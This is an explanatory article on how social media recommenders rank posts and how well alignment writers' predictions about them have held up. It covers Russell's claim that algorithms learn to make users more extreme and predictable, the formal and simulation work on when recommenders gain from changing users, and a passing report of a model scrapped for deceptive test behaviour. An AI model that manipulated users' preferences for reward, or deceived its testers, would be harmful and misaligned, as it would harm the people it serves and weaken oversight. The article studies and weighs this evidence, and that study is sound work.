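# Recommender systems as alignment's standard example, and how its predictions have held up

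## How a recommender works and what it was predicted to do

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Examples include Facebook's feed, TikTok's For You page and the suggestions beside a YouTube video. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users want. From about 2019, writers in that field used social media recommenders as their main real-world case of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. They predicted that such systems would manipulate people, radicalize some of them and polarize many more. Most predictions about misaligned AI concern machines that nobody has built yet, but researchers could test these because they concern products that billions of people already use.

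### Building a feed

Platforms don't have time to examine every post each time someone opens the app, so they select posts in stages. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs these stages from company blogs, engineering papers and leaks. Automated filters first remove posts that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough step called candidate generation then cuts the remainder to about 500 posts that the user might care about. (YouTube goes from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.) On platforms where people mostly see accounts they follow, the candidates are largely new posts from those accounts. On other platforms, a small model often chooses the candidates, and engineers sometimes train it to imitate the larger model that ranks them.

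Most of the controversy is about the ranking. For each candidate, a model estimates the probability that this user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Engagement is the general word for these measured actions. The models learn from logs of what people did before, and Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, boils their task down to one question: how did people similar to this user engage with posts similar to this one? The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

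$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + w_{\text{share}}\,P(\text{share}) + \dots$$

Engagement-based ranking puts the post with the highest score at the top. Experiments often compare it with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first.

The weights can change which post ranks first even when the predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from a user and a 0.5% chance of getting a reply, while a political jab has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply. If a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, the photo scores 0.15 and the jab 0.24, so the jab goes on top. If a reply counts only 2, the photo scores 0.11 and the jab 0.08, so the photo goes on top.

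No platform ranks posts by predicted engagement alone. Platforms also lower the scores of likely spam and clickbait, and a final re-ranking step breaks up runs of posts by the same author or on the same topic. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, puts the number of such adjustments in the hundreds. This complicates experiments that replace a platform's feed with a chronological one, because they remove many of the quality adjustments along with the engagement predictions. The predictions are also not very accurate for any one person. By Narayanan's figures, people on most platforms engage with less than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

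The 2022 outline still largely holds. X released its feed code in January 2026, and xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, though a model adapted from the language model Grok now makes the predictions. Some companies are merging the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, 2026) describes a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them. But separate stages are still the norm, even for generative recommenders, which use a language model to generate the identifier of the user's next item. Most of these pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

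### Where the optimization happens

Optimization happens in three places in a recommender, each with its own target and time horizon, so "the algorithm maximizes engagement" is imprecise. Whether a recommender could learn to manipulate people depends on which of the three drives its recommendations.

To train a prediction model, engineers give it a logged occasion on which a user saw a post. The model outputs a probability that the user clicked, and training adjusts the model to make that probability more accurate. Such a system is myopic, meaning that training rewards it only for predicting the next response correctly, not for later effects. If a video shown today makes someone easier to predict in March, today's training step doesn't reward the model for that. People or other software separately choose the weights on the predictions.

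Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that raise total reward over many steps, so later effects count. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. Each time a user requests videos, the system picks eight ranking weights, and the app shows the six videos with the highest scores. The system learns to minimize the time people stay away, $\sum_i \gamma^{i-1} T_i$, where $T_i$ is the gap between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next, and $\gamma$ (0.95 in the live system) makes distant sessions count somewhat less. It is therefore rewarded for forming a habit, though it can influence users only through the eight weights. In a live test against an older automatic method for setting weights, people opened the app 0.45% more often after about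 100 days, and the number of daily users settled 0.2% higher.

However, using reinforcement learning does not mean that a recommender optimizes for the long term. Chen and colleagues report that companies now routinely apply it to generative recommenders, but the usual reward is for matching the one item the user chose next in the log, which is as myopic as ordinary prediction. *OneMall* (2026) describes Kuaishou's shopping recommender, in which the ranking model supplies the reward, so the system's time horizon is no longer than the ranking model's.

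The company also shapes the product through A/B tests, in which a random subset of users gets a change and the others do not. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, reports that tests of one or two weeks typically inform the decision to launch, on measures such as clicks, posts viewed and quality scores. Managers may also judge a team's work over six to twelve months by comparing users with a holdout group that never received the team's changes. The company also has broader goals, such as daily users and revenue. Changes that raise use tend to stay, and over years of launches this amounts to a search for whatever keeps people on the app, whether or not anyone understands why it works. A change that made people use the app compulsively could pass the same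 test as one that found them better videos. So a product can drift toward changing its users even if every model inside it is myopic.

The tests also miss some effects. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's. A two-week test on watch time alone would have led YouTube to reject the change. A more fundamental limit, according to Narayanan, is that an A/B test assumes each user's behavior is independent of everyone else's. If a feed damages elections or journalism, the damage reaches people in both groups, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

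The people who post also adapt to the ranking. While YouTube ranked by clicks, before 2012, sexualized and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. American politicians grew less civil online as they learned that incivility drew attention. In Cunningham's simple model of why this happens, honest publishers run the most clickable headlines that are true, while dishonest ones choose from all possible headlines, so the most clickable headlines are disproportionately false. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people leaves these incentives in place, and everyone in it sees posts from the same supply.

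### Why a proxy can fail

Nobody can assign every post a number for how glad a person would be to have seen it, so platforms use a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimize for it. In Cunningham's example, if shops sold apples only by their looks, customers would get beautiful apples with little taste.

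Let a post's engagement be $E = V + B$, where $V$ is what the reader would value on reflection and $B$ is everything else that draws a click. Picking the few posts with the highest $E$ out of hundreds also picks posts with unusually high $B$. Readers may still be no worse off than with no ranking. If $V$ and $B$ are unrelated, the top posts will usually have above-average $V$ too, though less than their engagement suggests. The main harm comes when $V$ and $B$ are negatively correlated, for instance because the easiest way to win a click is to mislead. Many of the platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found negative correlations between quality scores and predicted engagement, which they called large, though they did not find them everywhere.

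### Terms from the experiments

A researcher who compares heavy users of a feed with light users learns little about the feed's effects, because the two groups differed to begin with. Assigning people to feeds at random makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the feed must be the cause.

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so they often report effect sizes in standard deviations (SD). An effect size in SD is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the outcome. If the outcome follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves the average person to about the 58th percentile of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.02 SD to about the 51st. Effects of the same size in SD on different outcomes, such as how angry the posts in a feed are and how people vote, are not comparable, because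 each is measured against the spread of its own outcome.

Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 points. If a new feed raises the second rating to 22, the gap falls to 53.

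Revealed preferences are what people's behavior suggests they want, and stated preferences are what they say they want. Platforms rely on behavior. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this is a fundamental mistake, citing the many users who seem to regret the time they spend. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference as one of degree, because a bookmark or a blocked account is better evidence of someone's considered wishes than a pause in scrolling. Stated preferences also have problems, since people may describe the person they would like to be, and survey answers are scarce. One platform told the 2024 workshop that its models' predictions of survey answers correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2.

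### Six predictions and what would test them

The warnings often came as a single story in which an algorithm designed to maximize clicks shows people angry posts, the people get angrier, and they click more. The story combines at least six claims, some of which can be true even if others are false.

The proxy claim is that engagement-based ranking gives people what they do not want on reflection. It gains support if users rate the posts in their engagement-ranked feed below those in some alternative, or if they drop the ranked feed after trying both, and it loses support if their considered ratings favor the ranked feed. Early hints were mixed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts near the edge of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. But Cunningham reports that platforms that asked users directly were often disappointed to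 find them fairly positive about material the company considered sensitive. People with engagement-ranked feeds reliably come back more, but this is weak evidence because either satisfaction or habit could explain it.

According to the amplification claim, engagement-based ranking favors angry and divisive content. The cleanest way to test this is with an audit, a study that records what a deployed system shows to real or simulated users. The audit compares the ranked feed with a baseline, a chronological feed from the same accounts. More anger in the ranked feed counts for the claim. If the difference vanishes once the followed accounts are the same, that counts against it, because the anger then came from the users' choice of whom to follow. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that people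 might prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow. A feed can therefore amplify anger and still give users what they want, which would confirm the amplification claim and count against the proxy claim.

The radicalization claim is that recommendations lead ordinary users step by step to extreme content. To support it, a study would have to find people with no earlier taste for such material who reached it by following recommendations, and who would have reached it less often without them. The claim is weaker if the audience for extreme channels consists mostly of subscribers, or of people who already hold the views and arrive from links elsewhere. Automated accounts can show that a chain of recommendations leads to extreme content, but not that people follow it.

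Polarization concerns what people think rather than what they see, and the claim is that ranking makes users' political attitudes more extreme or hostile. The natural test is to randomly assign people to feeds with or without ranking. If those with the ranked feed end up with more extreme positions, or a wider gap between how warmly they rate their own party and the other, that supports the claim. Finding no difference counts against it only if the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters. Cunningham and colleagues warn that changes to ranking seldom move attitudes enough for a typical experiment to measure. Even a large study with a precise null result can't rule out slow effects or effects that reach everybody at once.

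The most distinctive prediction from alignment writers is the predictability claim, that the algorithm learns to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Stuart Russell made the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), and the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) examined it. The post counts a preference as changed only if the person would choose differently given the same information. Introducing someone to a new channel therefore doesn't count, even though it makes their next clicks easier to predict. Good evidence for the claim would be that people who have used a recommender for weeks choose differently, and more predictably, from a fixed and familiar menu than people who haven't. The change should also be larger under a system that earns credit for later effects than under a myopic one. Better predictions alone wouldn't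 support the claim, because any model improves as it gathers more data about the same person. If choices from the fixed menu stayed the same, or changed just as much under a chronological feed, that would count against the claim.

The last prediction, the scaling claim, is that a more capable optimizer would do the same things with worse results. Evidence would support it if, across a series of increasingly strong systems with the same proxy and similar users, engagement kept rising while people's own later judgments became less favorable. Evidence would count against it if those judgments improved along with engagement. Platforms rarely provide such a series because they change their targets as their models improve. A stronger model with a better target doesn't test the claim, which is about stronger models with the same target. Meta's researchers, for example, have moved beyond clicks and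 likes to a survey question about whether people intend to come back, which *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) proposes as a better signal of long-term value.

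## How the example entered alignment writing and spread

Several of these claims predate alignment writers' interest in them. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser warned that personalized feeds and search results were giving people more of what they already liked and hiding opposing views. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci thought that recommendations also changed people's tastes. *How the internet may be turning us all into radicals*, in Maclean's, opens with her September 2017 talk in New York, "We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads". In a March 2018 newspaper column, she reported that YouTube had started offering her white supremacist videos after she watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies. Her evidence for this, the radicalization claim, was mainly what YouTube had recommended to accounts she used herself.

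Around the same time, Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against products that exploit people's psychological weaknesses. These critics were all writing about media companies and advertising, not about misaligned AI in general.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, proposed a new mechanism behind the worry. In a December 2018 interview, he was already arguing that the way to maximize clicks is to modify people to be more predictable, by feeding them material that moves them toward whichever extreme is nearest. He pointed out that drug companies face a regulator because they sell pills by the billion, while nobody had asked the platforms to show that their algorithms were safe.

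Russell returned to the example on February 25, 2019, at the public seminar recorded in the Long Now Foundation's *Possible Minds* (2019). According to an audience member's notes, *The Long Now Panel on Possible Minds* (Steve, 2019), he began with the "so-called 'filter bubble'" and described a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries to maximize click-throughs. He thus attributed Pariser's phenomenon to software changing what people like, rather than finding out what they like, as in Pariser's account.

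The best-known version is a paragraph in *Human Compatible*, which came out in October 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Social media companies typically design their algorithms to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items shown.
2. The more predictable a user is, the easier it is to find items that the user will click on, and the more money the company makes.
3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on.
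4. "Like any rational entity", the algorithm learns to change its environment to get more reward, and its environment is the user's mind.
5. So the algorithm makes people more predictable, and it often does this by making them more extreme.

Russell then listed the consequences, including the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract that underpins democracies, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. He acknowledged that the algorithm had "a helping hand from some humans". He ended the paragraph with the scaling claim, asking the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

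A platform earns revenue from a user's strong taste for something it can supply, not from predictability alone. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but brings in no revenue. Suppose a feed covers five topics. One user has a 20% chance of clicking on an item from any of them, while another has a 60% chance on one topic and a 10% chance on each of the other four. Both would click on a fifth of items picked at random. But a system that knows their tastes can get clicks on 20% of what it shows the first user and 60% of what it shows the second. If it could turn the first kind of user into the second, it would triple its clicks from that user.

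Nothing in this example is political. Someone who clicks on every cricket story is just as valuable as someone who clicks on every story about a stolen election. Russell's support for the idea that extremists are more predictable is an aside, quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*. He wrote that "die-hard centrists" perhaps also have a category of articles they reliably click on, but that it's not easy to imagine what it consists of. This reflects what he could imagine rather than anything measured. Even if extremists are more predictable, optimization would favor producing them only if that were easier or more profitable than producing cricket fans.

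Russell's argument depends mostly on the claim that the algorithm learns to change its environment. Myopic models get no reward for doing that, but Russell wrote as if reinforcement learning over long periods were the normal case. Researchers have since worked out formally which kinds of training create the incentive he described. His claim about political consequences needs a further argument, because fascism could revive for many reasons, and the passage doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from everything else that happened to politics in the 2010s.

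### What Russell has said since

Russell took the argument to a much larger audience in the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual lecture series. *Stuart Russell* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley, describes him as the first computer scientist chosen to give them. His first lecture aired on December 1, 2021. *This year's Reith Lectures ask* (Leszkiewicz, 2021) reports him as saying that content algorithms have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history". He described the same mechanism as in his book, almost word for word, except that users with more extreme preferences now "seemed to be" more predictable. Computing's *Social media* quotes him repeating the scaling claim, saying that today's algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds" and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate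 people far more effectively.

He was more careful in a World Economic Forum podcast soon afterwards. When the host asked how AI drives polarization, he replied that "we actually don't know the answer". He said the companies held the relevant data, trillions of events a week, and even Facebook's own oversight board couldn't see it. He called outsiders' analyses suggestive but not conclusive, and said the algorithms had learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". These claims are much weaker than his earlier one, which blamed the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, although he didn't present them as a change of position.

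Russell also described the mechanism slightly differently in that interview. He said that a chain of content makes someone "more susceptible to clicking" on whatever comes next, which avoids the problem of the predictable user who never clicks. Each item gives only a small nudge, he argued, but hundreds of nudges a day for days on end can change someone a lot. He thought the companies hadn't intended this but were reluctant to change it because it brought in revenue. He added that the clickbait and disinformation industries had hijacked the process. Their involvement complicates any test of his argument, because propagandists could polarize people through a feed even if its algorithm had learned nothing about changing minds.

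The caution doesn't appear in getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of an interview Russell gave to the Foresight Institute, which was online by 2024. In this version, the systems first learned to promote clickbait, and even respected newspapers began writing headlines that withhold the story. Repeated exposure to slightly more extreme content then moved people toward predictable positions. The summary calls this "not just a worrying anecdote but a mathematical result": hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes the variables it leaves out to extreme values. But such a result applies only where the optimizer can move the omitted variable and gains by moving it. A theorem can't establish whether a feed can shift someone's politics or whether its training rewards the shift, because those depend on the users and the software.

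By 2026 journalists were asking Russell about newer systems. That autumn, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quoted him on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model that had behaved deceptively in tests. "I think it's about time", he said. It's unclear whether he would still make the social media argument in its 2019 form.

### Recommenders as a cause to work on

In May 2019, five months before Russell's book appeared, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* made a different kind of case to effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. It opened with the Center for Humane Technology's claim that conversations about when technology will surpass human capability "overlook a much earlier point where technology exceeds human vulnerabilities". Vendrov and Nixon defined an aligned recommender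 as one that serves what people would want if they had more information and more time to think. It might let users describe a goal such as getting fit, or show them each month how they had divided their time and ask how they would like to divide it.

Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate of the direct harm on the time people spend using recommenders. They took 2.4 billion hours a day as a round figure for all recommenders, with Facebook, YouTube and Netflix together accounting for over 2 billion. That comes to 100 million person-years every year. They assumed that aligned recommenders would make this time 1% better, which puts the loss at 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. They guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full time on the problem, and that another 100 could solve a large part of it within a few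 years.

But their main argument was that work on recommenders would help align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They thought the two shared technical problems, such as learning from scarce human feedback, understanding values that people express in ordinary language, and resisting manipulation. Intelligence agencies and spammers constantly attack recommenders, which tests robustness harder than anything in a laboratory does. Researchers would also find out quickly whether an idea worked, because billions of people use these products.

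Vendrov and Nixon estimated the benefit to AI safety using two figures from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the AGI problem is worth 3 billion QALYs a year and that doubling the effort on it would cut the risk by about 1%. They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10% of AGI alignment, which would reduce the risk by 0.01 to 0.1%. The resulting benefit is 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year, about as large as the direct benefit. On 80,000 Hours' scoring system, they gave the direct problem 20 to 23 points and the contribution to AI safety 23 to 26, compared with 20 for climate change and 27 for AI risk as a whole.

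These numbers are very uncertain. The 1% improvement is an assumption, and they thought the direct cost could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. Vendrov added that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". They also gave about a 30% chance that their economic model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis. The model assumes that companies will adopt aligned recommenders once someone shows that they are practical and profitable, so outside work can only make adoption happen sooner. Their median guess was three years sooner.

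They also listed ways the project could backfire. Well-behaved recommenders might make the public trust AI too much. A system that can reduce anger can also be used to increase it. A feed that suppresses anger would also suppress justified anger, such as anger at a government that failed to prepare for a hurricane.

The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang made a similar case in 2020, with more emphasis on the good a recommender could do. He wrote that YouTube's recommendations produced about 70% of its billion hours of daily viewing, so an aligned version could promote vaccination, effective charities and careful thinking about evidence. He also expected scientists, engineers and politicians to take up this work more readily than work on hypothetical machines. When a commenter objected that he hadn't compared the benefits with those of other causes, he cited a Facebook experiment in which hiding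 some positive or negative posts changed the tone of users' own posts. That experiment shows that a feed can influence behavior, but not how many people would get vaccinated. Hoang's goal also differs from that of Vendrov and Nixon, who wanted recommenders to serve each user's considered wishes. Promoting vaccination to someone who has thought about it and doesn't want to hear more would go against those wishes.

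### From forums to films

The example soon reached general readers. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) introduces AI alignment with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent robot that turns the world into a paper clip factory. It then presents YouTube as "the most alarming example" of misalignment already happening, citing reports that the site's algorithm recommended increasingly extreme and conspiratorial videos to increase viewing time.

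Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* that September, with Tristan Harris as its leading voice. The film portrays a feed algorithm as three men at a control panel who study a teenage boy and choose what will bring him back to his phone. Viewers could easily come away thinking that the software understands the boy and plans several moves ahead, which is not how a myopic prediction model works. Harris has since moved from social media to AI in general. The notes for *AI Expert*, his November 2025 episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, open with his warnings that AI will blackmail people and hack democracy before mentioning his part in the film.

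Russell made the argument on several podcasts, and other researchers brought up recommenders in interviews. In May 2021 the AI company Imbue (2021) interviewed Dylan Hadfield-Menell about a model in which optimizing a proxy first helps people and later harms them, unless they can keep updating the proxy. The episode's highlights include better recommender systems as an application. Stanford's 2021 survey of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) also described recommenders as misaligned with their users, and Wikipedia's article on AI alignment came to list platforms that optimize for click-through among its examples.

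The argument often lost details as it spread. Computing's article starts from Russell's point about predictability, then says that an algorithm does even better with posts that offend another group, because they draw more people into the fight. This is the amplification claim, which doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. *Algorithms that change us* quotes Russell's paragraph as its only evidence, then says how frightening it is that algorithms can modify our preferences so easily.

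### Early doubts

In April 2021 the economist Zach Groff asked whether anyone had evidence for Russell's claim, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He didn't doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system could learn to change people, but he was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. He argued that making someone's behavior more predictable is hard, so any gain would be too small to distinguish from noise, and small next to the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

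The noise may be less of an obstacle than Groff thought. If a video made people 0.01 percentage points more likely to click on each later recommendation, from a base of 5%, a randomized comparison could detect the effect with tens of millions of later recommendations in each group, assuming clicks were independent. Large platforms make far more recommendations than that. But a system learning from ordinary logs also has to work out which of the thousands of things a person saw contributed to a click weeks later. Groff's other point is harder to answer. The reward for an immediate click is large and easy to learn from, and a myopic system gets no other reward.

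The replies included arguments and leads, but none demonstrated that a recommender had changed anyone's preferences. One person pointed to a 2018 paper in which Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. The paper suggests that Facebook had built a system with some incentive to influence later behavior, but it doesn't show that the system did so. Another person mentioned people whose relatives had changed after years of watching Fox News. Groff answered that such stories were anecdotes, and that it was unclear whether the channel had changed what the relatives wanted or only what they believed.

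In the most useful reply, a commenter asked whether training would still produce an algorithm that recommends extreme videos if those videos did nothing to make viewers more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme videos get clicks right away. If so, a feed full of extreme content is almost no evidence that the algorithm has learned to change people, since a system optimizing only for immediate clicks would produce the same feed. Much of the evidence cited for Russell's argument has this problem.

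Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, questioned the evidence for harm in general. Vendrov and Nixon had written that recommenders damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalize people, and had linked to four sources. Two were news articles, which Shah gave no weight. The third was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and he couldn't see how it showed harm to relationships. The fourth did find that phones reduce cognitive capacity, but he asked why recommenders should be blamed when the cause could just as easily be email. He remained unconvinced either way about whether there was a major problem.

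Shah thought this mattered in practice, because without a specific problem to fix it's hard to know whether a change will help or hurt. If a feed took instructions in plain language, people might use it to collect proof that the other side is terrible, and polarization could get worse. If it followed people's considered judgments, they might vote out all the silly videos, find the result dull and leave. (He also objected that recommenders don't plan, which bears on what they can teach us about more capable systems.)

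On October 18, 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their post conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", but maintaining that their main argument didn't strongly depend on it. They are right about the AGI part of the argument, since researchers can learn from aligning a product whether or not it harms anyone. Their estimate of 1 million QALYs depends more on that evidence, because it assumes that current recommenders leave people measurably worse off than they could be. The concession had little effect on how people used the example elsewhere. Six weeks later, Russell gave the first of his Reith Lectures.

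### Why the example appealed

Alignment writers needed a real-world example. Their usual illustrations were thought experiments like the paper clip factory, or toy failures like the boat-racing program that OpenAI described in 2016, which drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Neither does much to persuade someone who thinks engineers would notice the problem and fix it. Recommenders were familiar and already running at enormous scale, and many people regretted time they had spent on them.

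The example also has the same structure as the feared superintelligence scenario. Nobody at YouTube wanted to radicalize viewers, just as nobody in Bostrom's story wants the world turned into paper clips. The company chose a target that sounded reasonable, and the system optimized for it too well. When harm appeared, the profits gave people a reason to keep the system running. Russell made the connection explicit in the World Economic Forum interview, saying that "the better the AI, the worse the outcome". A reader who accepts this account of YouTube has already accepted most of the reasoning about superintelligence.

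The example was also useful for building alliances. People who worry about present harms from technology often compete for attention and funding with people who worry about future catastrophe, but both could work on recommender systems. This probably helps explain why the argument spread so widely on so little evidence. It gave critics of social media a technical explanation for something they already believed, and alignment researchers could point to a disaster in progress. Neither group had much reason to check the other's claims, and the companies owned the data that could have settled the matter.

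### Berkeley turns to experiments

Russell's own center later gathered evidence through its Understanding Recommenders project, which published an outline of how feeds work in 2022. The project was more measured than the Reith Lectures. Luke Thorburn, one of its researchers, told Computing that "many people, though not all, prefer engagement-based algorithmic feeds" to chronological ones in certain contexts.

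CHAI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), announced in January, offered $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms and promised a field experiment testing up to five of them on consenting users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Most researchers outside a platform can't change its feed, so the team built a browser extension that intercepts the feed as the page loads and reorders, removes or adds posts. Each algorithm would run for about four months with about 1,500 people, and surveys at the start, middle and end would measure conflict, well-being and how well informed people were. With that many people, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, enough to move the average person to about the 54th percentile of the comparison group.

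To explain why they were running the challenge, the organizers wrote only that "many people believe" that what social media algorithms show affects what people know, how they feel and how they relate to each other. *Human Compatible* had treated those effects as established and discussed their consequences for NATO. The organizers acknowledged that the extension works only on desktop computers and can rearrange only the few hundred posts the platform has already picked. A new ranking also must not annoy people so much that they quit, because the groups would no longer be comparable if more people left one than another.

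Such an experiment can test whether a different ranking changes attitudes or well-being, but it can't settle the predictability claim.

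## Theory and simulation: when a recommender would learn to change its users

Part of the predictability claim is arithmetic. A system that maximizes clicks over a long period gains by changing people if the extra clicks it gets afterwards exceed the clicks it loses while changing them. *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017) made an early qualitative case that this could happen, two years before Russell's book. It argued that a sufficiently sophisticated "curator algorithm" could learn to manipulate a social network's users, because the network has vast data about them and measures their responses over both short and long periods. From 2020, other researchers built models in which a program could learn, or fail to learn, to change its users.

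### The incentive in numbers

Let $\theta_t$ stand for everything about a user at step $t$ that affects what they click on, such as tastes, beliefs and mood. The system shows an item $a_t$, and the user clicks with probability $r(\theta_t, a_t)$. Seeing the item may also change the user's state to a new one, $\theta_{t+1}$. A myopic system picks whichever item has the highest $r(\theta_t, a_t)$ now. A long-horizon system picks items to maximize the expected total over $n$ views:

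$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} r(\theta_t, a_t)\right]$$

A myopic recommender is scored only on the user's immediate response, so changing the user's later state can't raise its score. A long-horizon recommender is scored on the sum of responses over time, and today's item affects every later response in that sum.

Suppose a user clicks moderate items with probability 0.5 and extreme items with probability 0.4, but after seeing $k$ extreme items clicks extreme ones with probability 0.8. A myopic system shows moderate items forever, because 0.5 beats 0.4. A system that shows only extreme items expects $0.4k + 0.8(n-k)$ clicks, compared with $0.5n$ for moderate ones. Changing the user therefore pays only if

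$$0.4k + 0.8(n-k) > 0.5n, \quad \text{which means} \quad n > \tfrac{4}{3}k.$$

If $k$ is 300, the system gives up 30 clicks while it changes the user. It then gains 0.3 clicks per view, so it needs another 100 views to break even, and its horizon must be longer than 400 views. Someone who sees 30 posts a day reaches 400 views in about two weeks.

The example's numbers favor the predictability claim. If 300 extreme items raised the click probability only to 0.5, the system would never recover the 30 clicks it lost. If only a fraction $q$ of users change, and the system goes back to moderate items for the rest, the condition becomes $n > k + k/(3q)$. With one user in ten changing, the horizon has to exceed 1,300 views.

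Most long-horizon systems also discount the future. If the system runs indefinitely but each view counts only $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, changing the user is worthwhile only when $\gamma^k > 1/4$. For $k = 300$ items, $\gamma$ must be above about 0.995, so a system with a discount factor of 0.99 would do better not to change this user.

Then the system has to discover that the change is possible. If it learns by trial and error, it gets 300 disappointing results before the first good one. It could instead learn from old logs, if they include people who have watched hundreds of extreme items. But those people probably liked such items to begin with, so the items would seem to change people more than they do, and a system trained on the logs might try to change people who won't change.

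The example also suggests that, in a real feed, a system changing its users to get more clicks later would show them items they are currently less likely to click on, which a myopic system wouldn't do.

A myopic recommender is not rewarded for changing its users, but they may change anyway. If the user had initially clicked extreme items with probability 0.55, the myopic system would have shown those items from the start, and the user would still have changed after seeing 300 of them.

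Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the long-horizon result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their theorem covers a user with two possible states and a one-way switch between them. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it (0.8 versus 0.5 in the example), every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

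They also show that shortening the horizon does not always solve the problem. In their clickbait example, misleading headlines get more clicks today but make the user trust later recommendations less. A myopic system always shows these headlines, while a system with a longer horizon avoids them because they reduce later clicks. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Whether the clickbait system has an incentive to influence people depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues say it does, because every optimal policy changes the user compared with a system that does nothing. Other researchers use a narrower definition, under which a system has an incentive only if it benefits from the change in the user. Russell's argument is about this narrower kind of incentive, which the clickbait system lacks because it gains nothing from the user's loss of trust.

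### How a myopic learner can stop being myopic

Myopic training ought to rule out the narrower kind of incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested whether it does in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive present if some behavior would improve the system's performance. The incentive is hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behavior even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. The system may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or the problem is too hard.

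One test is a game that a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points and one that always defects averages −0.5, but a myopic learner should defect every time because the benefit of cooperating comes later. With ordinary training, the learners did so.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better, so their copies spread. Many populations ended up cooperating, even though each learner had trained only on its immediate reward. This happened more often with large populations and frequent replacement.

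Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, kept cooperating in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore the future completely. This happened because a program that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, and that earlier cooperation raises its current score. Cooperation therefore tends to coincide with good scores, and the method attributes those scores to it.

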